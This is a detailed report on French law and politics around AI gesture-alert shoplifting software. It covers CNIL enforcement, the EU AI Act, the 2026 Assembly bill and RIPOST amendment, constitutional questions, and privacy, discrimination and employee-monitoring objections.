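The CNIL would struggle to inspect every French shop that uses gesture alerts. In 2025 it carried out 323 inspections, issued 143 formal notices and imposed 83 sanctions across the whole economy and the public sector. At that rate, it would need six to nine years to visit the 2,000 to 3,000 shops that Midy counted, even if it inspected nothing else. The CNIL also oversees hospitals, ministries and banks, and it received 6,167 reports of data breaches that year.

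Complaints help the regulator decide where to look. It received 20,150 in 2025, of which about 3,800 (19 percent) concerned commerce and property. But customers can complain about gesture analysis only if they know it is happening. Failing to inform them is itself a breach, and it may also keep the regulator from discovering other breaches.

The fine against La Samaritaine, a Paris department store, shows that chance can play a part in enforcement. In August 2023, after a rise in thefts, the store put cameras disguised as smoke detectors in two stockrooms. The cameras could also record sound. Employees discovered them, and the store took them down in September. According to the CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025), the regulator learned of the cameras from a press article that November and received a complaint soon afterwards. It fined the store €100,000 in September 2025.

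That case shows that the CNIL will punish a shop for unlawful cameras, even when the shop has a real theft problem. It did not involve gesture alerts, and hidden microphones are much easier to condemn than software attached to visible cameras. The CNIL has also acted on automatic video analysis in the public sector. In December 2024, it announced the results of its inspections of software such as BriefCam, used by the state and several municipalities (CNIL, 2024).

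Enforcement against a city can also take years. The CNIL inspected Nice in April 2023 and issued a formal notice in November 2024, requiring the city to provide an impact assessment and ask for the CNIL's opinion. The CNIL gave its opinion in May 2025, and the court ruled in January 2026. The process took nearly three years, even though the CNIL knew from the start which city was involved and where the cameras were.

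The CNIL can target Veesion more efficiently than thousands of individual shops, and it has inspected the company. Chatelain told the committee that the CNIL had criticised Veesion for failing to comply with the GDPR, and asked why Parliament should change the law instead of enforcing it. Midy replied, in effect, that legal limits would be better than uncontrolled use.

A shopkeeper may be tempted to use the software despite the legal risk. It costs perhaps €200 a month, the owner can see alerts on his phone every week, and the chance of an inspection is small. Parliament is also considering whether to legalise the practice, so a shop may hope that the law will change before an inspector arrives. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small shop would never face anything close to that maximum, but it could have to stop using the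 software and lose what it had spent on it.

This explains why the software spread, but it doesn't make using it any more lawful. A shop cannot defend itself by pointing out that 2,000 others use it too, and it remains responsible even if the supplier says the product complies.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and imposes duties, such as human oversight and technical documentation, on those it classes as high-risk. It has applied in stages since 2 February 2025, when the bans took effect. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for a list of sensitive uses until December 2027 at the latest.

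None of the bans clearly covers gesture alerts. One concerns software that uses only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime, whereas theft software reacts to a movement the customer just made. Another restricts police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, but Veesion's software is used by shops, not the police, and does not identify people.

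It is less clear whether the high-risk list applies. Its section on law enforcement covers public authorities and those who act for them, so it probably does not include a supermarket that protects its own stock. But the list also includes "emotion recognition", which the Act defines to cover systems that infer people's intentions, as well as their emotions, from biometric data. The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not allow anyone to identify the person.

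Under that definition, the stick figure of a customer could be biometric data, and software that infers that she intends to steal could be high-risk. However, the Act's preamble excludes the simple detection of visible gestures and movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Veesion could therefore argue that its software only detects a hand going into a coat, and that the guard decides whether the customer intends to steal.

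This is probably the better reading, but it depends on what the product does. An alert that reads "suspicious gesture" comes closer to a judgement about intention than one that reads "hand near coat", which describes a movement. A supplier that advertises that its system spots thieves before they steal would also weaken its own case.

The French government has chosen the CNIL to check for systems banned under the Act and to supervise many high-risk ones, including those in biometrics, subject to Parliament's approval, according to the CNIL's annual report. The CNIL is already responsible for warning when high-risk AI threatens fundamental rights. These roles would let it examine suppliers' products as well as shops' use of personal data.

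Shops would still lack permission to use shoplifting detection software even if it were not classed as high-risk under the AI Act. Nice argued that its parking software was not high-risk, but the Conseil d'État ruled that the CNIL could reject the software even if that was true, because French law still did not authorise it.

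## What did Parliament try to authorise, and what became law?

The National Assembly voted twice in 2026 to let shops use gesture alerts, in February through the shop-camera bill and in July through an amendment to a larger public-order bill. Neither measure became law. The shop-camera bill was still stalled in the Senate in September, and a joint committee of deputies and senators removed the amendment before the public-order bill became law. The resulting RIPOST law extends algorithmic video surveillance in public places but does not authorise it inside shops.

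### From a permanent permission to a short trial

The original bill was much broader than the text the deputies adopted. According to *Rapport sur la proposition de loi n° 1142* (Midy, 2026), it would have added a permanent article to the Internal Security Code. Any shop or shopping centre particularly exposed to assault or theft could have run analysis software on its cameras to protect people and goods. The bill did not limit the software to live footage, so a shop could also have searched its recordings. The authorities could have restricted customers' rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use. The main limits were that the use had to be legitimate and proportionate, and that the software could not identify individuals or process sensitive data.

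Before the law committee met on 28 January, Midy wrote four amendments that replaced almost all of this. The committee adopted all four, three of them together with identical amendments from Élisabeth de Maistre. The amendments turned the permanent permission into an experiment lasting until 31 December 2031, removed protecting people from its purposes, and required each shop to get the prefect's permission. Philippe Gosselin, a former member of the CNIL's board, said that without the rewrite the text would not have got past the Constitutional Council. Midy had opened the meeting by calling the bill a small step, but withdrew the phrase after Hervé Saulignac objected that it was nothing of the kind.

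The 2031 end date was dropped within a week. Article 37-1 of the Constitution allows a law to include experiments only if their purpose and duration are limited, and Philippe Latombe told the committee that a nationwide trial lasting several years was in effect a general authorisation. Florent Boudié, who chairs the committee, favoured ending the shop trial on 31 December 2027. Parliament was then finishing a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics that would restart the Olympic experiment until that date, so a single committee could evaluate both trials if they ended together.

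Deputies adopted Boudié's amendment on 2 February by 65 votes to 17, with 26 abstentions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du lundi 2 février 2026* (2026). Julien Rancoule of the Rassemblement national had proposed the end of 2029 instead. He argued that nobody knew when the Senate would take up the bill, and that the government would then need time to issue its decrees. The Senate had still not passed the bill seven months later.

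The same evening, deputies narrowed the trial from all "places and establishments open to the public" to retail shops, supermarkets and shopping centres. They also deleted the last reference to assault, which left theft as the only risk in the text.

Boudié also wanted to restrict use of the software to ten départements with a lot of property crime and France's 34 international tourist zones. Midy opposed this, saying that about 3,000 shops already used the software and that he would not know how to tell shopkeepers in his own département, Essonne, to stop using it while those in neighbouring Seine-et-Marne carried on. Élisa Martin replied that he had just revealed the bill's real purpose. The adopted text contains no geographical limit.

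The Assembly adopted the bill on 16 February and sent it to the Senate the same day. By then the bill had a new title, about regulating shopkeepers' use of "automatic video analysis tools". In committee, Saulignac had asked for a title about regulating algorithmic video surveillance, but the Assembly accepted only the word "regulating".

### What a shop would have to do

Under the text that the Assemblée nationale sent to the Senate, a supermarket such as Freby's in Bordeaux would need more than its existing subscription and a sign, because several other people would have to act first.

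The government would first issue a decree, after hearing the CNIL's opinion. It would list the events the software may detect, the kinds of shop that may use it and the training staff need before they can see alerts, which must cover civil liberties and ethics. The choice of events would decide which of Veesion's eleven types of gesture remained legal. Martin asked several times which events the decree would list, but Midy left the matter to the decree. Latombe warned that a decree naming only "theft" would not work, noting that the Olympic decree had a precise list.

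The supplier would then need a certificate, for which it would have to show that its training data were relevant and representative, that the software logged every alert automatically, and that someone could stop the software at any time. It would also have to test the software in conditions similar to those of real use. Midy told the committee that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, would issue the certificates, but the adopted text leaves that choice to the decree. The text sets no minimum precision. It requires the authority to publish the certificate, but not the test results.

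The shop could only then apply to the prefect, with an impact assessment describing the expected benefit, the risks and the measures to reduce them. The prefect could agree only if the use was proportionate to the aim of preventing theft. The decision would have to give reasons and specify the person responsible, the area covered and how long the permission would last. Prefects would have to publish these decisions, which would give France its first official count of shops using the software.

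Once the system was running, the following rules would apply:

- The shop must tell customers about the software beforehand.
- The software may analyse footage only in real time and only to prevent theft.
- It may not use biometric data or facial recognition, or link its results to other databases.
- An alert may only point to a listed event. It cannot by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution.
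- People must stay in control of the software at all times.
- The shop must keep a register of what happened after each alert and of who had access to the alerts.
- Nobody may use the shop's footage to train the software.

The CNIL would enforce these rules with its usual powers. The committee that evaluated the Olympic experiment would also evaluate this one, and the government would have to give Parliament the report by 30 September 2027. The registers could help with the evaluation, because they would record what staff found when they followed up an alert.

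Veesion uses shop staff's feedback on alerts to improve its software, and the bill's ban on training would stop it from doing so with footage from French shops. Yet the bill also requires representative training data, and real footage from French shops is the obvious source. A supplier could use foreign footage or staged thefts, but Yao and colleagues found that a model can do much better on staged thefts than on real ones. When Cyrielle Chatelain asked where the existing training footage had come from, Midy suggested that the companies had used data from countries where such use was legal, but said this was only a hypothesis.

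The text also has no specific rule on how long a supplier may keep the clips it sends. Saulignac had proposed a limit of 48 hours, or 72 after an incident. Midy replied that the software keeps no images, so no limit was needed. But Veesion says it stores copies of its clips for 30 days.

The right to object is central to the CNIL's case against the software. Midy told the committee that he would table an amendment to remove this right, but the adopted text does not do so, which is its most important omission. The text also makes the software subject to the GDPR. The government might still remove the right by decree, which the CNIL accepts as a possible way of restricting it. Latombe doubted that this could work because, in his view, the Olympic law could set the right aside for a reason of general interest, and protecting a shop's stock was not such a reason. The bill would supply the specific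 authorisation that French law lacks, but it would not clearly settle what happens when a customer objects.

### The Olympic model

Midy took most of these safeguards from Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, which created the Olympic experiment. That article allowed software to analyse footage of sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances particularly exposed them to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It covered the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. Alerts could go only to the police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, and the security services of the SNCF and the RATP. The experiment ended on 31 March 2025.

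The two texts share their technical requirements, the ban on biometrics, the register and the rule that people stay in control. The Conseil d'État called this last rule "human primacy" when it examined the Olympic bill in December 2022.

The shop-camera bill applies the Olympic framework to a very different situation. The Olympic software helped public services during particular events, whereas in a supermarket it would help a private business every day. A prefect could authorise an Olympic deployment for a month at most, but a shop's permission could last until the end of the trial. The bill is stricter about notifying the public. The Olympic law let the authorities skip the notice if circumstances prevented it or if it would defeat the purpose, and the bill has no such exception.

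The bill also had less scrutiny than the Olympic law before it reached the Assembly. The government proposed the Olympic law, so the Conseil d'État gave its opinion first, but the shop-camera bill came from deputies. Stéphane Lenormand, of the centrist group LIOT, complained that it had arrived without an impact study, an opinion from the Conseil d'État or a formal opinion from the CNIL. Boudié answered that this was true of every bill that members of Parliament propose.

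The CNIL had answered Midy's written questions, but deputies drew opposite conclusions from its contact with the committee. Saulignac found the written answers chilling and quoted the CNIL's warning of significant risks to freedoms. Midy said the CNIL's experts considered the trial proportionate as long as shops informed their customers.

### Why theft is a constitutional problem

The Constitutional Council upheld the Olympic experiment on 17 May 2023. It found that the law respected the right to privacy because of a series of safeguards, which Midy lists in his report. The shop-camera bill includes most of these safeguards.

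| What the Council relied on in 2023 | Does the shop-camera bill have it? |
|---|---|
| The aim is to prevent breaches of public order | Arguably, since theft is an offence |
| Only events with particular risks of serious harm to public order; risks to property excluded | No, theft is the only purpose |
| The prefect may authorise only proportionate use | Yes |
| Permission lasts a month at most, and the prefect can end it at once if conditions change | No, it can last for the whole trial, and there is no rule on early withdrawal |
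| The public is informed | Yes, with no exceptions |
| The software detects only events listed by decree | Yes |
| No biometric data or facial recognition | Yes |
| People keep control of the software | Yes |

Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, of the centre-right party Horizons, said in committee that the Council had approved the software partly because the law ruled out its use for risks to property alone, whereas the shop-camera bill allowed it only for such risks.

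The bill could still be constitutional, because the Council judged the Olympic safeguards together and did not have to decide whether protecting property could ever justify such software. But the bill cannot copy this particular safeguard without losing its purpose, and it lacks the one-month limit. Its supporters need to explain why the Council should accept a less serious aim and longer permissions.

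On 2 February, Firmin Le Bodo said the committee had guaranteed the bill's constitutionality by copying the Olympic framework. That did not answer the doubt she had raised five days earlier, because the committee had left out that framework's exclusion of property.

Rancoule proposed that the software also detect assaults and medical emergencies, so that it would protect people too. Deputies rejected this on the floor by 75 votes to 21. Midy said a small on-screen alert would be little use to a shopkeeper during a robbery, and that linking the software to the police or a security company would make the trial too complicated. Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, the junior interior minister, did not want to confuse the shopkeepers' aim of stopping theft with the state's aim of protecting people. Both are reasonable points about policy, but Latombe had told the committee that the bill needed at least a clause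 on people's safety to justify setting aside the right to object.

Chatelain tried to bring the bill into line with the 2023 decision by limiting the software to terrorism and serious threats to public order. Her amendment, which would have left shopkeepers almost no permitted use of the software, lost by 66 votes to 15.

Midy's main answer was that people can avoid a shop but not the public spaces the Olympic cameras filmed, so the software intrudes less in shops and a less serious aim can justify it. The Council's 1995 decision gives him some support, because it accepted ordinary shop cameras as a way of preserving public order. Protecting goods can therefore be a legitimate reason to film customers.

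However, the 1995 decision concerned cameras that record, and the CNIL considers automatic analysis different in nature. The bill's scale would also count against it, because the Olympic software ran only at particular events, while the shop trial could cover everyday shopping anywhere in France. Midy said he was very comfortable predicting that the Constitutional Council would approve the text, and Saulignac was equally confident that it would not. Neither prediction is certain. The Council would probably get to decide, since sixty deputies can refer a newly passed law to it and the groups that opposed the bill have more than sixty.

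### How the parties divided

The right supported the bill, the left opposed it, and the centre was split. Midy's group, the pro-Macron Ensemble pour la République, was in favour, as were Horizons, the conservative Droite républicaine and the Rassemblement national. Olivier Fayssat, speaking for the right-wing UDR, said his group would probably vote for it too, although he wanted a permanent law and thought the rewritten bill would do neither good nor harm.

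La France insoumise, the Socialists, the Ecologists and the Communists opposed the bill, but an attempt to delete its only article failed by 83 votes to 30.

The centrist Démocrates, allies of the president, mostly planned to abstain, but Latombe said he would vote against. Their speaker on 2 February, Éric Martineau, had co-written a parliamentary report on security at the 2024 Games. He supported the software at large events at risk of terrorism, but did not want to extend it to protect private commercial interests. Paul Molac told the committee that the LIOT group would not support the bill, and his colleague Lenormand said on the floor that he doubted it would work.

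Boudié accused the Rassemblement national of inconsistency because it had voted against restarting the Olympic experiment for the 2030 Games. Rancoule replied that his party did not oppose the technology but wanted a separate law for it rather than a clause in a law about sport.

Several opponents also asked who had written the bill. Latombe said that Veesion had inspired it, if not drafted it, and noted that senators had tabled the same text word for word. Identical bills show that their sponsors coordinated, but not that a company wrote them. Midy said that he had questioned Veesion and was less interested in what was on a private company's website than in what Parliament would write into law.

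### The July amendment

While the bill waited in the Senate, its supporters found a faster route into law through RIPOST, a government bill on public order, security and "tranquillity". Article 19 of RIPOST already dealt with algorithmic video surveillance in public places. Senators debated that article on 20 May, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

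In July, the Assembly added the shop trial directly after Article 19. Midy, Marion and colleagues (2026) state in *Amendement n°844* that they are reusing the February bill. Nearly ninety deputies signed the amendment, including Boudié and the former prime ministers Gabriel Attal and Élisabeth Borne. Véronique Riotton also signed it. Latombe had cited her report on the 2030 Games as evidence that the software was bad at detecting risky behaviour.

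The amendment copied the earlier text so closely that one cross-reference kept the old numbering. The impact assessment was supposed to explain how the software would serve the purpose set out in paragraph II, but in the amendment the purpose had moved to paragraph I, and paragraph II was about the GDPR.

The deputies also copied the end date of 31 December 2027, which no longer made much sense. They had chosen it in February to match the trial in public places, but the final RIPOST law extended that trial to 2030. The date would also have left little time for the shop trial. In committee, Latombe had mentioned that the decree for an earlier law on digital regulation took eighteen months to appear. With the same delay, the decree for a law passed in the summer of 2026 would have appeared in early 2028, after the shop trial was over.

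Midy and colleagues justified the amendment by arguing that theft causes losses and that preventing it makes shops calmer for customers, in keeping with the aims of the RIPOST bill. They also cited the "success" of the Olympic experiment, though the evaluation committee had called the system's usefulness limited but real.

Under Article 45 of the Constitution, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill. In a submission to the Constitutional Council, La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited a recent application of this rule to algorithmic video surveillance. Parliament had extended the Olympic experiment through a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Council struck down the extension because it had no link to the original bill. Amendment 844 had a stronger link to its bill, because the RIPOST bill already covered public order and the same kind of software.

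When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators tries to agree on a single text. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that this committee dropped the amendment for the shop trial. The Council upheld almost all of the RIPOST law on 14 August, but it did not rule on the use of gesture alerts because the trial was no longer in the law.

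In September 2026, the February bill was still pending but stalled. If the Senate passed it unchanged, the trial would have little more than a year left, and the evaluation would be due three months before the trial ended. If senators chose a later end date, the bill would have to go back to the Assembly.

### What the RIPOST law allows in public places

Article 50 of the RIPOST law continues the Olympic experiment until 2030 and widens it. The authorities could previously use the software only at particular events, such as matches and concerts. They can now also use it around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, whether the risk is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. Each permission can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat continues.

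La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, expects this to make surveillance almost permanent in some places. A ministerial order will list the buildings, and the group fears it could affect every town in France. The group notes that the authorities have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. These examples show that the authorities interpret the risk broadly, although large crowds are an obvious target for terrorists. The new power's reach will depend mostly on the list, which the government had not published by early September.

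The law could perhaps cover a large shopping centre, in which case the police might use software to look for abandoned bags or dangerous crowds outside the entrance. But its purpose is still to protect people from terrorism and serious harm, so it doesn't give a supermarket the right to send its guard a clip of a customer hiding goods in her coat.

### A bill to make the technology permanent

Some senators want to go much further than the RIPOST law. *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (Verzelen, Médevielle and colleagues, 2026), tabled on 12 May, would create a permanent authorisation for every camera that a prefect has approved under the Internal Security Code, including cameras in shops. The aim is to protect people, property and public order. Permissions could last five years and be renewed, and suppliers could train their software on the footage,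 which the shop-camera bill forbids.

The ten senators argue that the Olympic experiment led to no proven abuse, that Belgium and the United Kingdom already use such software, and that the software needs more data to become effective. They also say that existing cameras contain the technology and that installers leave it switched off. This may be true of some recent models, but not of every camera, because Veesion has to connect its own server to a shop's video recorder.

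Their bill would do less for shopkeepers than its title suggests. Alerts would go to the same public services as in the Olympic experiment, not to shop managers or private guards. The senators' examples of what the software might detect include broken glass, stray animals, fires and people who have collapsed, but not theft. If Parliament passed the bill as it stands, the alert Freby received on his phone would still have no specific legal basis.

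## What are the privacy and fairness objections, and how are they answered?

Perfectly accurate software would remove some of the objections to gesture alerts. Without false alerts, guards would not follow customers for putting away their phones, and no group would be wrongly flagged more often than another. But the software would still analyse everyone, including people with nowhere else to shop, and it would flag people who steal because they are hungry as reliably as professional thieves. It could also be used for other purposes later.

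### Watching everyone to find a few thieves

The privacy objection is mainly about surveillance during ordinary errands. Cyrielle Chatelain told the law committee that the bill put at stake people's protection from surveillance while shopping or visiting the hairdresser or pharmacist. In a pharmacy, the shelf where a customer stops can reveal a health problem, and software that analyses hands near the shelves also analyses the hand that picks up a pregnancy test. On this view, the analysis itself is harmful, even to people who never trigger an alert.

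Élisa Martin made a broader version of the argument in the 2 February debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026). She said that the novel *1984* was less about controlling opinions than about making citizens give up their intimacy. Even honest customers who know that software is assessing their gestures may adjust their behaviour to suit it, for example by keeping their hands visible or not opening their own bags. Benoît Koenig of Veesion counts the effect on would-be thieves as a benefit. SAN reports him saying that they know there is AI in the cameras, "so they're going to be careful with what they do".

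Midy replied that this was a long way from Big Brother. He argued that the cameras are already there and the software only alerts the shopkeeper when to look. In that respect, customers could face less human surveillance in a shop with alerts than in one where a guard watches the screens.

Midy's case for the software is that hardly anyone watches the screens today. If he is right, most customers now shop unobserved, and the software would subject them to constant analysis. Flagged clips also go to several phones, whereas a recorder normally overwrites footage that nobody has looked at.

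Both sides cite the evaluation of the Olympic experiment. According to Midy's report, the evaluation committee found that neither the design nor the use of the experiment had harmed civil liberties. *Amendement N° 26* (Faucillon, K/Bidi and colleagues, 2026), a rejected attempt to delete the bill's only article, cites the same committee's warning that people could become accustomed to the technology as a means of surveillance. Gesture analysis may become easier to justify legally as it becomes more normal, because under the GDPR people's reasonable expectations help determine whether an organisation may use their data without consent.

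### Can customers shop elsewhere?

Midy's main answer on liberty is that customers who object to the software can go to another shop. The strength of this answer depends on how many shops without the software they can reach.

The table shows the chance that every shop within reach uses it, assuming that each shop decides independently.

| Shops within reach | If 1% of shops use it | If 50% do | If 90% do |
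|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 3% | 59% |

About one French shop in a hundred uses the software today, so almost everyone can avoid it if they know which shops have it. If half of all shops used it, a customer with five shops nearby would still nearly always have an alternative, but a customer with two would have none in a quarter of cases. Midy's argument about choice would therefore weaken as more shops adopted the software, and he said he wanted to help "all the shopkeepers of France" right away.

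One shop's decision to install the software influences its neighbours' decisions. If notices at the door send thieves to shops without it, as Hervé Saulignac predicted, those shops will have a strong reason to install it too, and a whole town centre could adopt it within a few years.

Places with a single shop are a harder case, though perhaps not the most urgent one. Small rural shops may be among the last to get the software because of its cost. The only supermarket in a small town is more likely to buy it because it has more stock to lose. People in cities can also lack a choice when they need a pharmacy. French pharmacies take turns opening at night and on Sundays, so a parent who needs medicine for a feverish child at midnight has to go to the one on duty.

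Shoppers who want to avoid a shop's cameras can drive to another supermarket if they have a car, but those without one may have to pay a bus fare or a convenience store's higher prices. Ordering online avoids the cameras but gives the retailer a name, an address and a list of purchases.

Customers cannot choose unless they know about the software. Saulignac complained that some large stores hide even their ordinary camera notices in the middle of the small-ads board. Some shops do put up posters announcing the software. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net linked to pictures of such posters and urged readers who saw one to tell the manager that the software was illegal.

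Midy argues that people can avoid a shop but not the street. That is reasonable for now, but it does not hold for everyone. Better accuracy would not help a customer who objects to the analysis itself.

### Who gets flagged

Jean-François Coulomme put the discrimination argument most strongly, telling the committee that wherever such technologies operate, they target the poorest, ethnic minorities and the homeless, and that alerts then lead to more checks on them. Chatelain argued that AI made by people and trained on human data reflects and amplifies stereotypes. She said that the CNIL and the Defender of Rights, France's equality watchdog, had already found discriminatory biases in AI.

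Koenig answered that the algorithm analyses only how parts of the body move over time, not what people look like. Midy argued that the software would be less biased than people. A guard may follow someone around the shop because of their skin colour or clothes, he said, but the software analyses neither. Martin criticised the software by saying that 80 percent of shoplifting is opportunistic and that thieves therefore have no typical profile. But if that is true, a guard who picks people by their looks will miss most thieves, which is an argument for judging gestures instead.

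Neither side gave the committee any measurements. Coulomme said that an algorithm would mistake a Black person holding a forehead thermometer for an armed terrorist. That example concerns software that recognises objects in a picture, where the colour of the hand is part of the input, so it is weaker evidence about a system that works from joints and limbs. La Quadrature du Net's *Reponse consultation CNIL* (2022) argues that algorithmic surveillance affects the most vulnerable people first, because they spend the most time outdoors. This argument is about streets and does not apply directly to shops.

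A similar argument does apply to shops, because people who shop more often pass the cameras more often and would face more false alerts even if the software treated every visit identically. At the illustrative false-positive rate of 2 percent used earlier, someone who does one big shop a week can expect about one false alert a year, while someone who makes five small trips a week, perhaps because they have no car or cannot afford to stock up, can expect about five.

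Veesion's software recognises bags as well as movement, and several of its alert types concern bags or pushchairs, so the defence that the software analyses only movement is also incomplete. A customer with a pram or a rucksack can trigger alerts that a customer with a basket cannot.

### The evidence on unequal errors

Among the groups most likely to face extra false alerts, the evidence is strongest for people who bring their own bags. Koenig told Sud Ouest (2024) that putting an item into a bag was one of the gestures the cameras were meant to detect, but many customers do this as they shop and pay at the end. Shops can switch off Veesion's alerts for shopping bags but not for personal bags and backpacks, so customers who carry a backpack because they cycle or walk with a stick can still trigger false alerts.

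The evidence is weaker for parents. The pushchair category shows that Veesion treats a pushchair as a possible hiding place, but not how often the software flags parents who are putting a dropped toy back under the blanket. Shops can switch this category off, but then they also lose its alerts about real thefts.

The argument that the software is unfair to disabled customers is based on how it works, not on measured errors. A wheelchair user may put groceries on her lap, a movement towards the body that looks like concealment. A person with an insulin pump may reach under their clothes several times a day. The university models described earlier learn only from normal shopping and flag whatever is unusual. If their training footage includes few people who walk with a frame or have a tremor, those people's ordinary movements will look unusual. Veesion trains its software on labelled examples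 of theft, which may reduce this problem, but it too needs enough examples of disabled people shopping honestly.

In one documented case of unequal error, the Olympic software mistook homeless people for abandoned objects. A system with no information about income can therefore still make mistakes that fall on poor people, because poverty affects where people sit and what they carry. The case does not show that gesture alerts are biased against poor people, since the Olympic software had a different task.

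### How bias can enter without faces

Bias can enter through the training labels. Suppose an annotator has under a minute to judge a clip and is quicker to mark it as suspicious when it shows a teenager in a tracksuit. A model that receives only stick figures cannot learn to recognise tracksuits or skin colour, but it can learn movements that are common in the clips marked suspicious, such as keeping both hands in the pockets, and then flag anyone who moves that way. Shop staff can add to this bias when they classify alerts, since Veesion uses their answers to improve the software.

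Appearance can also affect the result before the stick figure exists, because the software has to find the elbows and wrists in an ordinary picture. This is harder when a dark sleeve is against a dark shelf or the folds of a long robe hide a hand. A misplaced wrist could cause the software to miss a theft or flag one that didn't happen. If such errors are more common for some kinds of clothing or skin, they will carry over into the later stages, even though those stages never process the original image.

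Camera placement affects whom the software monitors. A shop that points its best cameras at baby milk will get more alerts about parents than one that points them at whisky. The choice of districts also matters. When deputies discussed how to limit the trial, Coulomme suggested, with evident irony, holding it in Neuilly-sur-Seine and Versailles, two of the wealthiest places in the Paris region. If half the shops in one district used the software and a tenth of those in another did, residents of the first would face five times as many false alerts per visit, even if error rates were identical.

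The last route is how staff respond to alerts. Suppose the software sends ten false alerts about young men and ten about older women, and the guard follows up six about the men and two about the women. The men face three times as many confrontations, even though the software made the same number of mistakes about each group. Midy's comparison between fair software and a biased guard leaves out that the guard still decides what to do with each alert. The software could make him fairer by drawing his attention to people he would have ignored, but it could also give him a respectable reason to approach the people he already suspected.

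More accurate software would reduce most of these harms because it would produce fewer false alerts, but it could still work badly for a particular group even if its average accuracy were high. It also wouldn't stop a guard from letting one real thief off with a warning and calling the police on another.

### A model nobody outside can inspect

Critics call the software a black box, and Coulomme complained that companies never publish its code, settings or training data. *Amendement N° 2* (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026) would have prevented shops from getting permission for their cameras until the CNIL had audited the software. It would also have banned automatic analysis altogether. The junior interior minister called the combination contradictory, and deputies rejected the amendment by 83 votes to 31.

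Some of the criticism is out of date or about other products. According to the amendment, the software flags harmless behaviour such as sitting, standing and running, but none of these is on Veesion's list of gestures. The list also partly meets Martin's demand to know what behaviour the software looks for, but it does not show how the software distinguishes suspicious hand movements from innocent ones, or how often the software gets this wrong for different groups.

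Even legislators had trouble checking the facts in the committee debate. Chatelain, citing Veesion's website, said the company processed images on its own servers. Midy answered that everything stayed in the shop and no images went to outside servers. He seems to have been right about where the analysis happens but wrong about the clips, since Veesion stores copies of those it sends. When Chatelain pressed him about compliance, Midy said the companies had told him, when he asked, that they could follow existing and future rules. He added that it was not his job to check their practices.

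Records of the system's decisions and independent tests on varied customers would show more than inspecting its code, because a neural network's code does not explain why a particular gesture received a high score. Philippe Latombe asked for compulsory logs for this reason, saying that some municipal police forces had been unable to check their own facial recognition software because it kept none. The bill would require logs, but not the publication of test results.

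Secrecy would be less dangerous if the software were more accurate, but outsiders need some access to check its accuracy. Even then, a customer approached by a guard would have no easy way to find out what the software had flagged or to show that it was wrong.

### From theft to other uses

La Quadrature du Net calls the repeated extension of the Olympic experiment a "strategy of small steps" that it says prevents a proper public debate. Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy from La France insoumise, told the committee that governments always extend such experiments whatever the results. If the evaluation is poor, he said, they blame the installation or a lack of data and carry on.

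Expanding the software's uses in shops would take little technical work. Julien Rancoule, who wanted it to detect assaults and medical emergencies too, said this meant adding only "a little word" to the bill, because existing products could already do it. Helping a customer who has collapsed is a good reason to use a camera, and many people would welcome it, but other uses would be less popular. Martin imagined software that looks for political placards or for people entering a church. Supermarkets have no obvious reason to want this, but the example shows that whoever chooses the categories in a gesture-classification system can use it for their own purposes.

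Ordinary shop cameras already serve purposes beyond preventing theft. Rancoule, who worked in private security for eight years, said that investigators often asked supermarkets for recordings in cases of domestic violence and money laundering. He said this to defend keeping footage for a month, and solving such crimes is plainly useful. But customers filmed to prevent theft may not expect investigators to use the footage as evidence about their marriage or finances.

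Chatelain predicted that shopkeepers annoyed by false alerts would ask for more intrusive analysis to reduce them. If she is right, trying to improve accuracy could make the privacy problem worse, because knowing who a customer is, or what she did last week, might help to interpret an ambiguous gesture. Sandra Regol, another Ecologist deputy, said that some suppliers advise shops to keep old footage because thieves are often regular customers. Midy interrupted to say that the law forbids this.

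Supporters of the bill reply that Parliament can set limits on the software and maintain them. The bill allows the software only to detect theft and excludes biometrics. Veesion (2023) also says that doing without facial recognition or customer tracking is one of its founding commitments, although a company can change its commitments more easily than Parliament can change a law. Midy argued that legislation would help stop the worst uses by reaffirming that facial recognition in shops is illegal. Sophie Ricourt Vaginay said that refusing to legislate only lets the technology advance without limits.

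Recent events do not show that expansion is inevitable, since deputies narrowed the bill to theft and rejected Rancoule's amendment, and the joint committee removed the shop trial from the RIPOST law. The critics have better evidence in the software's history, because thousands of shops adopted it without a specific law and politicians then cited their use as a reason to pass one. A new legal limit is less reassuring when so many users have ignored the last one.

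### The people who work in the shop

The cameras analyse a full-time employee for 35 hours a week, 70 times as long as a customer who spends half an hour in the supermarket. She also cannot switch shops without changing jobs. Some of her work may resemble theft. For example, an employee who prepares online orders takes many products quickly and puts them into bags, which is similar to the gesture Veesion calls "shelf sweeping".

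An employer could use the alerts to watch staff as well as customers. Trade figures for missing stock include theft by employees, so shops have a motive. The bill's only purpose is to prevent theft, but it does not limit this to theft by customers. The register of what happened after each alert would protect the public by keeping a record, but it could also show managers which cashiers had ignored alerts on their phones. French labour law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, but staff would have little choice about accepting it.

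Staff also have to act on alerts. Coulomme asked what a shopkeeper was supposed to do when his phone rang because somebody was behaving oddly in aisle three. Midy answered that shopkeepers were expected only to make sure the customer went through the till, not to throw themselves at thieves.

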